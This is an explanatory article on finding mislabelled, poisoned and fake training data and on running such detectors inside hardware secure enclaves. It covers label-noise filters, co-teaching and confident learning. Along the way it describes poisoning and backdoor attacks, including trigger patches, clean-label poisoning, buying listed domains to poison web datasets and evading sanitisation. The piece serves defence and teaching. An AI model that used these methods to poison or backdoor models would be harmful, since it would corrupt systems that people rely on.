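# Detecting mislabelled, poisoned and fake data in machine learning, and running the detectors inside secure enclaves

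## What dirty, poisoned and fake data are, and what a secure enclave does

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn from examples. To build a spam filter, engineers collect emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. These marks are called labels. A training procedure then adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The adjusted program is called a model, and a model that sorts inputs into classes, as a spam filter does, is called a classifier. If some labels are wrong, or someone has slipped invented emails into the collection, training can carry the errors into the model.

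Dirty data is training or input data that is wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. Researchers have been building detectors for it since the 1990s, at first to catch mistakes by human labellers and later to catch attackers as well. Much of the data that needs checking is private. A hospital may want help finding wrong diagnoses in its archive of scans but be unwilling, or legally unable, to show the scans to the company that runs the detector. It could instead use a secure enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware closes off from the computer's own operator. The data go in encrypted and the detector runs inside, so the operator never gets a readable copy.

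### Four kinds of dirty data

The most common kind of bad data is the honest mistake, such as when someone labelling animal photographs in a hurry marks a husky as a wolf. A training example with a wrong label, whatever the cause, is called a mislabelled example. Wrong labels spread through a dataset are called label noise, and the noise is symmetric when every wrong class is equally likely. Real mistakes are seldom symmetric, since people confuse huskies with wolves far more often than with teapots. Honest mistakes also don't change in response to the method used to find them, which helps the defender.

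Attackers do respond, and the standard vocabulary for what they do comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest final edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes accidental flaws such as inaccuracy, so it does not cover the husky. A draft of the next edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is open for public comment until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) describes the new edition's focus as attacks on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers.

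Data poisoning is deliberately adding or changing training data to alter what a model learns. One form, availability poisoning, degrades the model's overall performance until it is no longer worth using. For example, an attacker might send a company spam containing many words from ordinary business email. The next time the company trains its spam filter, words like "invoice" and "meeting" count as signs of spam, and the filter starts blocking legitimate email. Vassilev and colleagues date an attack of this type on spam filters to 2008. In a cruder version, label flipping, the attacker gives examples the wrong labels, and may have to mislabel a large share of the training set to do much harm.

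A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some of the stop signs in the training photographs and relabel those pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained model then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. BadNets, the first backdoor attack of this design, used a small patch on images in 2017. In later clean-label attacks, every poisoned example keeps a correct label. The attacker usually needs more poisoned examples, but checking the labels finds no errors.

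The taxonomy separates backdoors from targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and changes the model's answer on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance.

Bad inputs can also reach a model already in use, even if its training data is clean. Vassilev and colleagues use the term evasion for cases where an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by putting black and white stickers on a road sign. Many attempts in practice are cruder. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, pictures of somebody else or deepfakes. An input can also be bad without an attacker. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) discusses inputs from a substantially different distribution than the training data, and suggests that a self-driving car faced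 with one might slow down and stop.

Fake data can fall under any of these headings. A survey answer that a bored respondent made up is ordinary dirty data, a deepfake at the login screen is a bad input, and a fabricated web page is poison if somebody planted it for a model to learn from. Planting such a page takes little skill. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content.

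It is also hard to tell from the data alone whether a wrong label is an accident or an attack, because both can look the same. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its users' messages and turned offensive within a day. Stoica and colleagues mention it when discussing data from unreliable sources, some with deliberately inaccurate labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it as the first real-world poisoning attack. They also list campaigns that sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and an attack that fed ransomware variants to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware family. All of these systems kept learning from new material after release, which allowed attackers to influence them.

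### Where a detector can act

A defender can look for dirty data before, during or after training, or check each input once the model is in use. The defender has different material to work with at each stage.

Before training, a defender can inspect the examples, their labels and sometimes a record of where each example came from. Removing suspicious examples before training the final model is called data sanitisation. An early method from the spam-filter work trains a model with and without each example, and leaves the example out if including it lowers accuracy. Accuracy must be measured on data the attacker has not touched, so the method needs a clean reference set, a small set of examples that the defender trusts and compares others against. Other methods need no reference set. They train several models on different parts of the suspect data and take a vote, assuming that there are too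 few errors to change the majority.

During training, the defender can also track how well the model fits each example, usually by its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. An example whose loss stays high while the loss of similar examples falls may well have a wrong label. Some training methods leave out the worst-fitting examples. Others split the data into separate parts, train one model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote, so that a single poisoned example can affect only one model. This limits the damage but doesn't identify the poisoned examples.

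A defender who has the trained model can examine its representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at its inner layers as it processes an input. The backdoored classifier labels both stop signs with a yellow square and genuine speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons, so their representations may fall into separate clusters. Finding those clusters requires the suspect training data as well as the model. Someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger usually has only the model and perhaps a clean reference set. They can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably pushes inputs into one class, or they can train a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the second classifier requires training thousands of comparison models first.

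When a trained model is in use, the defender has one new input to check and usually very little time. The input has no label to check, because the model is used to predict it. The detector can compare the input with trusted examples, or pass it to a person when the model has low confidence in its answer. A commercial detector of phishing pages used the second method. Among 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the elaborate optimisation common in the research literature.

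A check at one of these points is a poor substitute for a check at another. Availability poisoning usually shows up after training, because measured accuracy drops. The same test misses a backdoor, because the model does well on every input without the trigger. But the defender has two chances to catch a backdoor, because the attacker has to get the trigger into the training data and then into an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control of both. Sanitising data before training cannot help against a doctored input that arrives after training.

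How well detection works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the poison to evade it, for example by using fewer poisoned examples and making them look more ordinary. Vassilev and colleagues report that sanitisation works better against backdoors when a relatively large fraction of the data is poisoned, and less well against stealthy attacks.

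### Error rates when poison is rare

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of bad examples it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good examples it flags. Most detectors give each example a score and flag those above a threshold the defender chooses. A lower threshold raises both rates, so either rate means little without the other.

Neither number is the probability that a flagged example is really bad. That also depends on the base rate, the share of bad examples in the whole collection. Take 1,000,000 documents of which 250 are poisoned. The figure is realistic, since fewer than 300 poisoned files can be enough to mislead a language model, as Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*. Suppose the detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which sounds good. The expected counts are:

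| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 237.5 | 12.5 | 250 |
| Clean | 49,987.5 | 949,762.5 | 999,750 |
| Total | 50,225 | 949,775 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 50,225 documents, and fewer than 0.5% of them are poisoned. In general, if p is the base rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is

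TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If p is 0.00025, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.024%, or one clean document in 4,200, for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned. The same detector does far better on mislabelled data, a common problem. If 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, about 68% of the examples it flags are mislabelled, so a person correcting labels by hand could usefully work through the list.

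How bad the result for rare poison is depends on what the defender does with the flagged documents. Reading all 50,225 at a minute each takes about 837 hours. Deleting them unread removes 5% of the collection, which a developer with plenty of text might accept, but a detector that reacts to unusual writing would also remove a good deal of genuine text. Either way, about 12 or 13 poisoned documents remain, and the defender does not know which they are.

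### How an enclave works

On an ordinary rented server, the operating system can read the memory of every program, and so can the hypervisor, the software that lets several customers' virtual machines share one computer. Whoever controls either of them can read the hospital's scans. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs code and data in isolation from the rest of the machine, including its operating system, and a secure enclave is the isolated area that a TEE creates. If the hospital sends its scans to a detector in an enclave, the process runs roughly like this:

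1. The processor sets aside memory for the enclave and blocks all other software, the operating system included, from reading it.
2. The processor encrypts what the enclave stores in that memory, using a key that the operator does not have. An administrator who copies the memory chips gets scrambled bytes.
3. As the detector loads, the processor computes a measurement of it. This is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the code.
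4. The hospital sends a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed report that ties together the measurement, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is its own, which rules out an old report, and that the measurement matches the detector it agreed to. This exchange is remote attestation: a signed hardware report lets a distant party check which code an enclave is running.
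5. The hospital encrypted its scans before uploading them. It now releases the key to them, locked with the enclave's public key so that nothing outside the enclave can open it. The enclave decrypts the scans, runs the detector and sends back an encrypted list of suspect labels.

Types of enclave hardware differ in how much software they put inside the protected boundary. Intel SGX protects part of a single program, called a process enclave. This leaves the hospital with relatively little code to trust, but programmers have to adapt their software because the operating system stays outside the boundary and the enclave relies on it for files and network connections. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Ordinary machine-learning software runs there almost unchanged, but the hospital has to trust much more code. The measurement taken at launch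 covers only what is present then, so the system has to separately measure any script that the virtual machine downloads later. People commonly call all of these "enclaves", though strictly the word refers only to the SGX kind.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a protected virtual machine is of limited use if the data leave it in readable form on the way to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's hardware extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential state, the system encrypts the links between processor and GPU and among GPUs, and the GPU releases its session keys only after two attestation reports have been checked, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who both work at a company called Confidential.ai, put the loss of speed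 for well-configured language-model use at about 1 to 3%. The isolation is a strong barrier but not an absolute one, because there are known attacks on enclave hardware.

### What attestation cannot establish

Attestation shows which code ran, but not whether the data were true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about oracles, which fetch outside data for a protected program. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, if a radiologist at the hospital labelled a malignant tumour as benign, the enclave would correctly decrypt the wrong label and pass it to the detector the hospital approved, which might or might not catch the error.

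Cryptographic hashes of web data have the same limit. When a dataset's publisher supplies a hash for each page, a developer who downloads the page later can tell whether its content has changed since, but a page that was already false when the publisher hashed it still passes the check.

An enclave can still help with detection. It lets several hospitals pool scans that none of them would show the others, which gives the detector more examples to compare. It can also prove that the agreed detector ran with the agreed threshold and, if the code also hashes the data, that the examples that passed screening are the ones used in training. However, it prevents the cloud operator from inspecting the data. An operator who could read the uploads might notice a thousand nearly identical documents arriving from one account. With an enclave, the operator sees only encrypted files, so any check on their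 content has to be in the code that the parties agreed on beforehand.

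## Early experiments on finding mislabelled examples

A wrong label often stands out because similar examples have a different one. If a photograph labelled "wolf" looks almost the same as three photographs labelled "husky", its label is probably worth checking. The earliest filters used fixed rules based on this idea to discard examples. By the 1990s, researchers were testing such rules by deliberately changing some labels and counting how many of the changed labels the filter caught.

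### Two forerunners

*Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) analyses a rule that deletes each example whose label differs from the most common label among its K nearest neighbours, the K other examples whose measurements are closest to its own. The rule then gives a new input the label of its single nearest neighbour among the remaining examples.

Wilson wanted to improve classification, not to find labelling mistakes. In the mathematical model, every label is correct but the classes overlap. Suppose that, among photographs of a certain appearance, 80% show huskies and 20% show wolves. The best possible classifier labels them all "husky" and is wrong 20% of the time, a minimum known as the Bayes risk. Copying the label of the single nearest neighbour is wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Editing with K = 3 deletes about 90% of these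 wolves and 10% of the huskies, which leaves wolves as less than 3% of the remaining examples and reduces the error to 21.7%. Wilson calculated that, with very many examples, the error after editing with three neighbours is at most 1.149 times the Bayes risk. Using 20 neighbours lowers that limit only to 1.066, so Wilson doubted that using more than three was worthwhile.

The improvement comes from discarding genuine wolves. The rule would also discard a husky mislabelled as a wolf, but it cannot distinguish that husky from a wolf that looks like a husky, and every later filter has some version of this problem.

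In *Robust Decision Trees*, John (1995) filtered training data with decision trees, models that classify records through a series of questions, such as whether a loan applicant's savings exceed a certain sum. A tree can grow extra branches just to fit a few odd records. C4.5, the standard program of the time, therefore prunes the tree, replacing a branch with a single answer when it estimates that this will reduce errors on new data. The pruned tree misclassifies some of the odd records. John's method discards every training record that the pruned tree misclassifies, builds a new tree from the rest, and repeats until the tree classifies all the remaining records correctly.

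Across 21 databases, the resulting trees were on average 29% smaller than ordinary C4.5 trees and about as accurate (84.9% against 84.4%). On a database of tic-tac-toe positions, which contains no errors but is hard for decision trees to learn, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.2% because the filter discarded good data. For most of the other databases, John had no record of which labels were wrong, so he could not count how many of the discarded records were mislabelled.

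### The filter of Brodley and Friedl

John's trees also had to judge records they had been built from, so a wrong label could influence its own verdict. Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl avoided this by testing each example only with classifiers that had not trained on it. They developed the method for maps of land cover made from satellite data, presented it in 1996, and gave the full analysis three years later. As Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, describe it, the filter works like this:

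1. Split the training data into n parts.
2. Set one part aside and train m different learning algorithms on the other n − 1 parts.
3. Let each of the m classifiers predict the labels of the part set aside. A prediction that contradicts an example's label counts as a vote against the example.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, until every example has had m chances to attract a vote.
5. Discard an example if more than half of the classifiers voted against it (the majority filter), or only if all of them did (the consensus filter).
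6. Train the final model on what is left.

In the main experiments, n was four and m was three. The learners were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear machine, which computes a weighted sum of the measurements for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The experiments mixed algorithms because any reasonable model's prediction should differ from a wrong label, whereas one learner may misclassify a genuine exception that another classifies correctly.

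### How often the votes go wrong

Suppose each of the three learners errs on 20% of examples, independently of the others. An error means either voting against the label of a correctly labelled example or failing to vote against the label of a mislabelled one.

If three learners err independently, each with probability 0.2, the majority filter is wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. It therefore discards 10.4% of the good examples and keeps 10.4% of the bad ones. Both rates are about half the 20% error rate of a single learner.

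The consensus filter discards a good example only if all three learners err, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. But it keeps a bad example if at least one learner errs, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. In a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 wrong labels, the majority filter would discard about 90 bad examples and 94 good ones, while the consensus filter would discard about 51 bad and 7 good.

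Real learners do not err independently. They train on the same data, so if many wrong labels follow one pattern, they may all learn that pattern. An unusual but correctly labelled example is likely to be hard for every learner, and so is any example whose measurements lack the information needed to classify it. If all three learners err on exactly the same examples, both filters have the same 20% error rates as a single learner.

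The land-cover results fell in between. At a 20% noise level, a filter using only the nearest-neighbour classifier discarded 24% of the good examples and kept 24% of the bad ones. The table compares Brodley and Friedl's results with those expected from three independent learners, each with a 24% error rate.

| Filter | Good discarded, if independent | Good discarded, observed | Bad kept, if independent | Bad kept, observed |
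|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 14.5% | 20% | 14.5% | 18% |
| Consensus | 1.4% | 7% | 56% | 42% |

All four observed figures are closer to the single learner's 24% than they would be if the learners made errors independently. The consensus filter discarded five times as many good examples as expected under independence, but it also kept fewer bad ones than expected. The other two learners may have been less accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifier, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. For three independent learners to discard 7% of the good examples, each of those two would have had to vote against more than half of the correct labels.

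### The 1999 experiments

Brodley and Friedl chose five datasets in which they expected people to make labelling mistakes:

- land cover at 3,398 places on Earth, in 11 classes, from monthly satellite readings of vegetation;
- 690 credit-card applications, approved or refused;
- 2,310 small patches of outdoor photographs, in seven classes such as sky, brick and grass;
- 2,056 patches of photographs of country roads, in nine classes;
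- 3,833 days in north-west Victoria, Australia, graded from 1 (no bush fire) to 8 (severe fire).

The researchers asked experts which classes people were likely to confuse, and switched labels only within those pairs. Grassland could become wooded grassland and sky could become foliage, but a day without fire was never relabelled as a day with one. Noise levels ran from 0 to 40%. At 20%, each example in a confusable class had a 20% chance of getting the wrong label. The share of the whole training set that changed differed from the noise level, because some classes belonged to no pair and others to several. Each result is an average over ten runs. In each run, the researchers added noise to the 90% of the data used for training and tested the final model on the other 10%, which kept its original labels.

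The table gives the accuracy of the final model, in per cent, for one learner per dataset.

| Dataset (final learner) | No added noise, no filter | 20% noise, no filter | 20% noise, majority | 20% noise, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover (nearest neighbour) | 87.3 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 82.8 |
| Credit (linear machine) | 83.5 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 81.5 |
| Outdoor scenes (nearest neighbour) | 96.2 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
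| Roads (decision tree) | 80.0 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| Fire (decision tree) | 62.0 | 60.1 | 71.4 | 68.1 |

On the first four datasets, the majority filter recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. Even at the 40% noise level, it raised accuracy on the road data from 59.0% to 77.4%. On the credit data at that level, it made little difference (74.0% with the filter, 72.6% without), and the consensus filter lowered accuracy slightly, to 70.7%.

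The filter failed on the fire data, even though these data appear to show the largest gain over the original labels. With no added noise, the majority filter kept about 2,096 of the 2,481 fire-free days in the training set but only about 49 of the 972 days with a fire. It removed every day of severity 7 and nearly every day of severity 8. A model trained on the remaining days predicts "no fire" almost every time, which is correct on roughly 70% of days, so a defender who looked only at accuracy would have thought the filter was working. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the weather measurements could not separate the grades of fire, or that the grading was too subjective to learn.

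Good examples also made up a large share of what the filters removed from the other datasets. At the 5% noise level in the land-cover data, the majority filter caught about 95% of the planted errors, but these were only 101 of the 569 examples it discarded. The consensus filter discarded 266 examples, of which 92 were planted errors. Some of the rest may have been real mistakes in the original labels, which the researchers had to count as correct. Land-cover labels are open to dispute, since the three existing maps behind the dataset agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface.

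Brodley and Friedl advise using the consensus filter when data are scarce, since it discards fewer good examples, and the majority filter when data are plentiful. The majority filter did better on average in their tests, which suggests that wrong labels left in the data did more damage than the loss of good examples. When the amount of noise is unknown, they lean towards the consensus filter because it should do little harm to a mostly clean dataset.

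It is uncertain how well these results apply to real mistakes, because the experimenters introduced the errors themselves. They chose realistic pairs of classes but picked the examples within each pair at random, so most wrong labels had correctly labelled examples around them. Real errors can come in blocks. For example, some land-cover maps record the vegetation that would grow naturally in a place instead of the crops planted there. The learners may all reproduce such an error, leaving no votes against it. Test labels from the same map would contain the error too, so measured accuracy would stay high. The experiments also did not include an attacker trying to get past the filter, who could place wrong labels close together so that they support one another.

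### Later ensemble filters

*Ensemble Methods for Noise Elimination in Classification Problems* (Verbaeten and Van Assche, 2003) got different votes from a single decision-tree algorithm by training it on several versions of the training set. It used error-free puzzle and chess datasets and flipped up to 40% of the labels, so any removed example whose label had not been flipped was certainly correctly labelled.

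One set of filters trained each tree on all the data except one part, and another used bagging, which trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement. As trees were added, the first set's consensus filter removed more examples, because leaving out smaller parts made the training sets more alike and the trees agreed more often. The bagging consensus filter removed fewer, because its trees remained diverse and each extra tree made unanimity rarer. It was the most cautious of all the filters, and on the artificial puzzles it discarded almost no good examples.

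Verbaeten and Van Assche also tried boosting, which trains models in rounds and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Mislabelled examples should end up with the highest weights, so the filter removed the examples with the highest weights after a set number of rounds. It was imprecise even though it was given the exact share of wrong labels. Once the trees concentrated on fitting the wrong labels, correctly labelled examples became harder to classify and also gained weight.

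All these filters learn from the noisy data they are supposed to clean. Sáez, Galar and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce this problem in *INFFC* by filtering in stages. Their method takes a majority vote of three classifiers, sets aside the suspected examples, retrains on the rest and votes again on every example. It removes a suspect only if a score based on the labels of its neighbours also points to an error. The cycle repeats until it finds few new suspects.

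They tested it on 25 datasets with up to 30% of the labels changed at random. At the 30% level, it removed 87% of the changed labels and 13% of the other examples. The Brodley and Friedl majority filter removed 92% and 24%, and Wilson's editing rule removed 88% and 27%. Although the new filter caught slightly fewer errors, the models trained after it were the most accurate on average, at every noise level and with all three of the learners tested. Sáez and colleagues attribute this to the good examples it kept, whereas the 1999 results had suggested that leaving errors in did more harm than discarding good examples. The filter still had difficulty when errors were rare. At the 5% level, it removed 88% of the changed labels and 11.6% of the other examples, which means about seven in ten of the discarded examples would be good. The noise was also symmetric, which is less realistic than the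 1999 noise, for which experts chose the classes likely to be confused.

There is some disagreement about whether to filter when the only aim is an accurate classifier, since one can instead train several models on the noisy data and let them vote on each new input. Brodley and Friedl found that voting could not replace filtering. On the land-cover data at 30% noise, voting alone reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for voting after the majority filter. *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks* (Smith and Martinez, 2013) compared the two approaches on 54 datasets and found that voting did significantly better than filtering unless the data were very noisy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because filtering made little difference to voting on the land-cover data at noise levels up to 10%. But voting alone does not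 produce a list of suspect labels, which a hospital would need if it wanted to correct the diagnoses in its archive.

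## Experiments on label noise with deep networks

John's filter could find wrong labels because a pruned decision tree misclassifies some of its own training data. A deep network, which is a neural network with many layers, can fit every label it trains on, right or wrong, so after enough training it misclassifies none of that data. But it usually fits the correct labels first, and many newer detectors rely on wrong labels being fitted later.

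### Memorisation and the small-loss rule

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) built on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks fitted pure noise without needing much longer training. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can only fit them by memorising individual examples. Arpit and colleagues asked whether networks fit real data the same way. They trained a small network for one epoch, a single pass through the data, from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network got many of the same examples right, and many of the same ones wrong, in nearly every run. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns before they memorise exceptions.

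One explanation is based on how training adjusts the network after each small group of examples, in the direction that lowers its loss on them. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), examples that share a pattern push the network in a similar direction, while the pushes from wrong labels are inconsistent and tend to cancel out.

A small calculation shows how this exposes wrong labels. Take 100 similar photographs of huskies, 80 labelled "husky" and 20 wrongly labelled "wolf". Early in training, the network cannot yet tell the photographs apart, so it gives all of them the same probability q of being a husky. The usual loss for one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its label. The total loss is therefore

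−80 ln q − 20 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.8. At that point each correct label has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and each wrong label a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Removing the 20 examples with the highest loss removes exactly the wrong labels. If training continues, the network memorises each photograph, all 100 losses approach zero and the difference disappears.

This is the basis of the small-loss rule, which treats the examples with the smallest losses early in training as correctly labelled. The rule works only if the defender measures the losses before the network memorises the errors, and if wrong labels are a minority among similar examples. It also shares a weakness with Wilson's editing rule, since a correctly labelled wolf that looks like a husky has a high loss too.

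### Co-teaching

A network that chooses its own training examples may keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, therefore trained two networks that choose examples for each other:

1. Start two networks with the same design but different random weights.
2. Show both the same group of 128 training examples.
3. Let each network select the examples on which its own loss is smallest.
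4. Update each network using only the examples that the other one selected.
5. Repeat with new groups, and lower the share of examples kept as training goes on.

In epoch T, each network keeps a share R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1) of the examples, where τ is the share of wrong labels, which the researchers assumed they knew. With 45% wrong labels, each network keeps 77.5% of the examples in the fifth epoch and 55% from the tenth onwards. It keeps nearly everything at first because it has not yet memorised the errors and its losses are not yet a good guide to which labels are wrong.

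The main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as dog, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. Han and colleagues added symmetric noise to some copies of the training data and pair noise to others. With pair noise, all the mislabelled images in a class get the same wrong label, as when people confuse two similar breeds. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The version of MentorNet tested here applies the small-loss rule with a single network.

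| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 47.6 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

With symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from the small-loss rule, and the second network adds only two or three points. It adds far more with pair noise, where loss separates correct labels from wrong ones less well. In the husky calculation, 50% symmetric noise over ten classes would give correct labels a loss of 0.69 and wrong ones 2.89. With 45% pair noise, the losses would be 0.60 and 0.80, so a small error by one network could easily give wrong labels the lower loss.

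The results also depend on τ. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 45% pair noise, accuracy was 87.6% when τ equalled the true noise rate, 97.9% when it was 1.25 times the true rate, and 69.5% when it was 1.5 times the true rate. A defender with real data would have to estimate the noise rate first, and these results suggest that a bad estimate could greatly reduce accuracy.

### Confident learning

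Co-teaching is designed to train a better classifier, whereas confident learning produces a list of suspect labels and an estimate of how often each class is mistaken for each other class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) tests each example with a model that was not trained on it, as Brodley and Friedl did, but uses the model's probabilities as well as its predicted class.

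Let p_j(x) be the probability that the model gives to class j for example x, and n_j the number of examples labelled j. The threshold for class j is the model's average confidence in j on the examples that carry that label:

t_j = (1/n_j) × the sum of p_j(x) over all x labelled j.

The method then fills in a table C, where C_ij is the number of examples labelled i for which p_j(x) ≥ t_j. If an example reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts only for the most probable of them. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out.

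Suppose there are ten photographs, six labelled "husky" and four labelled "wolf":

| Photograph | Label | p(husky) | p(wolf) | Confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | husky | 0.95 | 0.05 | husky |
| 2 | husky | 0.90 | 0.10 | husky |
| 3 | husky | 0.90 | 0.10 | husky |
| 4 | husky | 0.85 | 0.15 | husky |
| 5 | husky | 0.48 | 0.52 | none |
| 6 | husky | 0.12 | 0.88 | wolf |
| 7 | wolf | 0.20 | 0.80 | wolf |
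| 8 | wolf | 0.30 | 0.70 | wolf |
| 9 | wolf | 0.40 | 0.60 | wolf |
| 10 | wolf | 0.90 | 0.10 | husky |

The husky threshold is the average of p(husky) over photographs 1 to 6, which is 4.20/6 = 0.70. The wolf threshold is the average of p(wolf) over photographs 7 to 10, which is 2.20/4 = 0.55. The counts are:

| | Confidently husky | Confidently wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled husky | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled wolf | 1 | 3 |

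The method flags photographs 6 and 10. For photograph 5, the model gives "wolf" a slightly higher probability, but the method does not flag it because 0.52 is below the model's usual confidence for wolves. A simple rule that flagged every disagreement would have flagged photograph 5 too.

To estimate the overall noise, the method scales each row of the table up to the full number of examples with that label. One in five of the counted husky labels looks wrong, which scales to 1.2 of the six husky labels. One in four of the wolf labels looks wrong, which gives 1 of the four. The total estimate is 2.2 wrong labels in ten, or 22%. A variant called pruning by class uses these estimates to decide how many examples to remove from each class, starting with those whose labels the model is least confident in.

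Northcutt and colleagues added random label errors to CIFAR-10, making some confusions more likely than others, and reported better results than seven other methods, including co-teaching. Their method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, people may mislabel leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but they are no more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a leopard than a sharp one.

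### The area under the margin

The area-under-the-margin score uses the whole course of training. A network computes a raw score for each class before converting the scores into probabilities. The margin of an example is the raw score for its given label minus the highest raw score for any other class. The method averages this margin over all epochs and flags the examples with the lowest averages as possibly mislabelled. The margin for a correct label usually becomes positive early and stays positive, while the margin for a wrong label may be negative for many epochs and turn positive only when the network memorises the error. For example, margins of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2 over five epochs average −0.6, so the label still looks suspicious even though the network predicts it by the end.

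### Filtering data as they arrive: RAD Duo

The methods so far work on a complete dataset, but many systems receive data in batches and keep learning. *Robust (Deep) Learning Framework Against Dirty Labels and Beyond* (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2019) proposes three methods for learning from data with wrong labels, and suggests running such a system in a secure enclave. The first method, RAD Duo, pairs the classifier the user wants with a second network, the label-quality model, which checks labels.

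1. Both models train on a first batch in which every label is correct.
2. When a new batch arrives, the quality model predicts the label of every example. If its prediction matches the given label, the example is accepted.
3. The classifier predicts the labels of the remaining examples and accepts those where its prediction matches.
4. The system discards the examples whose labels both models contradicted.
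5. Both models train on the accepted examples and wait for the next batch.

This amounts to a consensus filter with two voters, applied to a stream. The researchers tested it with 30% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and about 3,300 FaceScrub photographs of 20 celebrities. They compared it with training on every example and with a perfect cleaner that corrected every wrong label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

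| Dataset | No selection | RAD Duo | Perfect cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.63 | 73.89 | 81.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.01 | 33.99 | 53.61 |
| FaceScrub | 43.16 | 46.47 | 67.07 |

RAD Duo achieved about 71% of the accuracy gain that perfect cleaning would have given on CIFAR-10, but only 17% on CIFAR-100 and 14% on FaceScrub. Ghiassi and colleagues explain that when both models are inaccurate, they either accept too many wrong labels or discard too much good data. A classifier that recognises only 34% of images disagrees with about two-thirds of the correct labels it checks. For part of the training on CIFAR-100, a classifier trained without data selection was more accurate than RAD Duo because it had more data to learn from, but it fell behind later as it fitted the wrong labels.

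RAD Duo also needs a lot of trusted data to start with. The clean first batch contained 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for each CIFAR dataset and 639 of the 2,639 for FaceScrub. The comparisons did not include a classifier trained on that batch alone, which would have shown how much the filtered batches added.

### Relabelling by an expert: QAL

Discarding suspicious examples loses the information in them, and paying an expert to relabel them all may cost too much. The second method, QAL, sends the expert only the examples the quality model is least certain about. Both models here are support vector machines, an older type of classifier that draws boundaries between classes. The least certain examples are those closest to a boundary.

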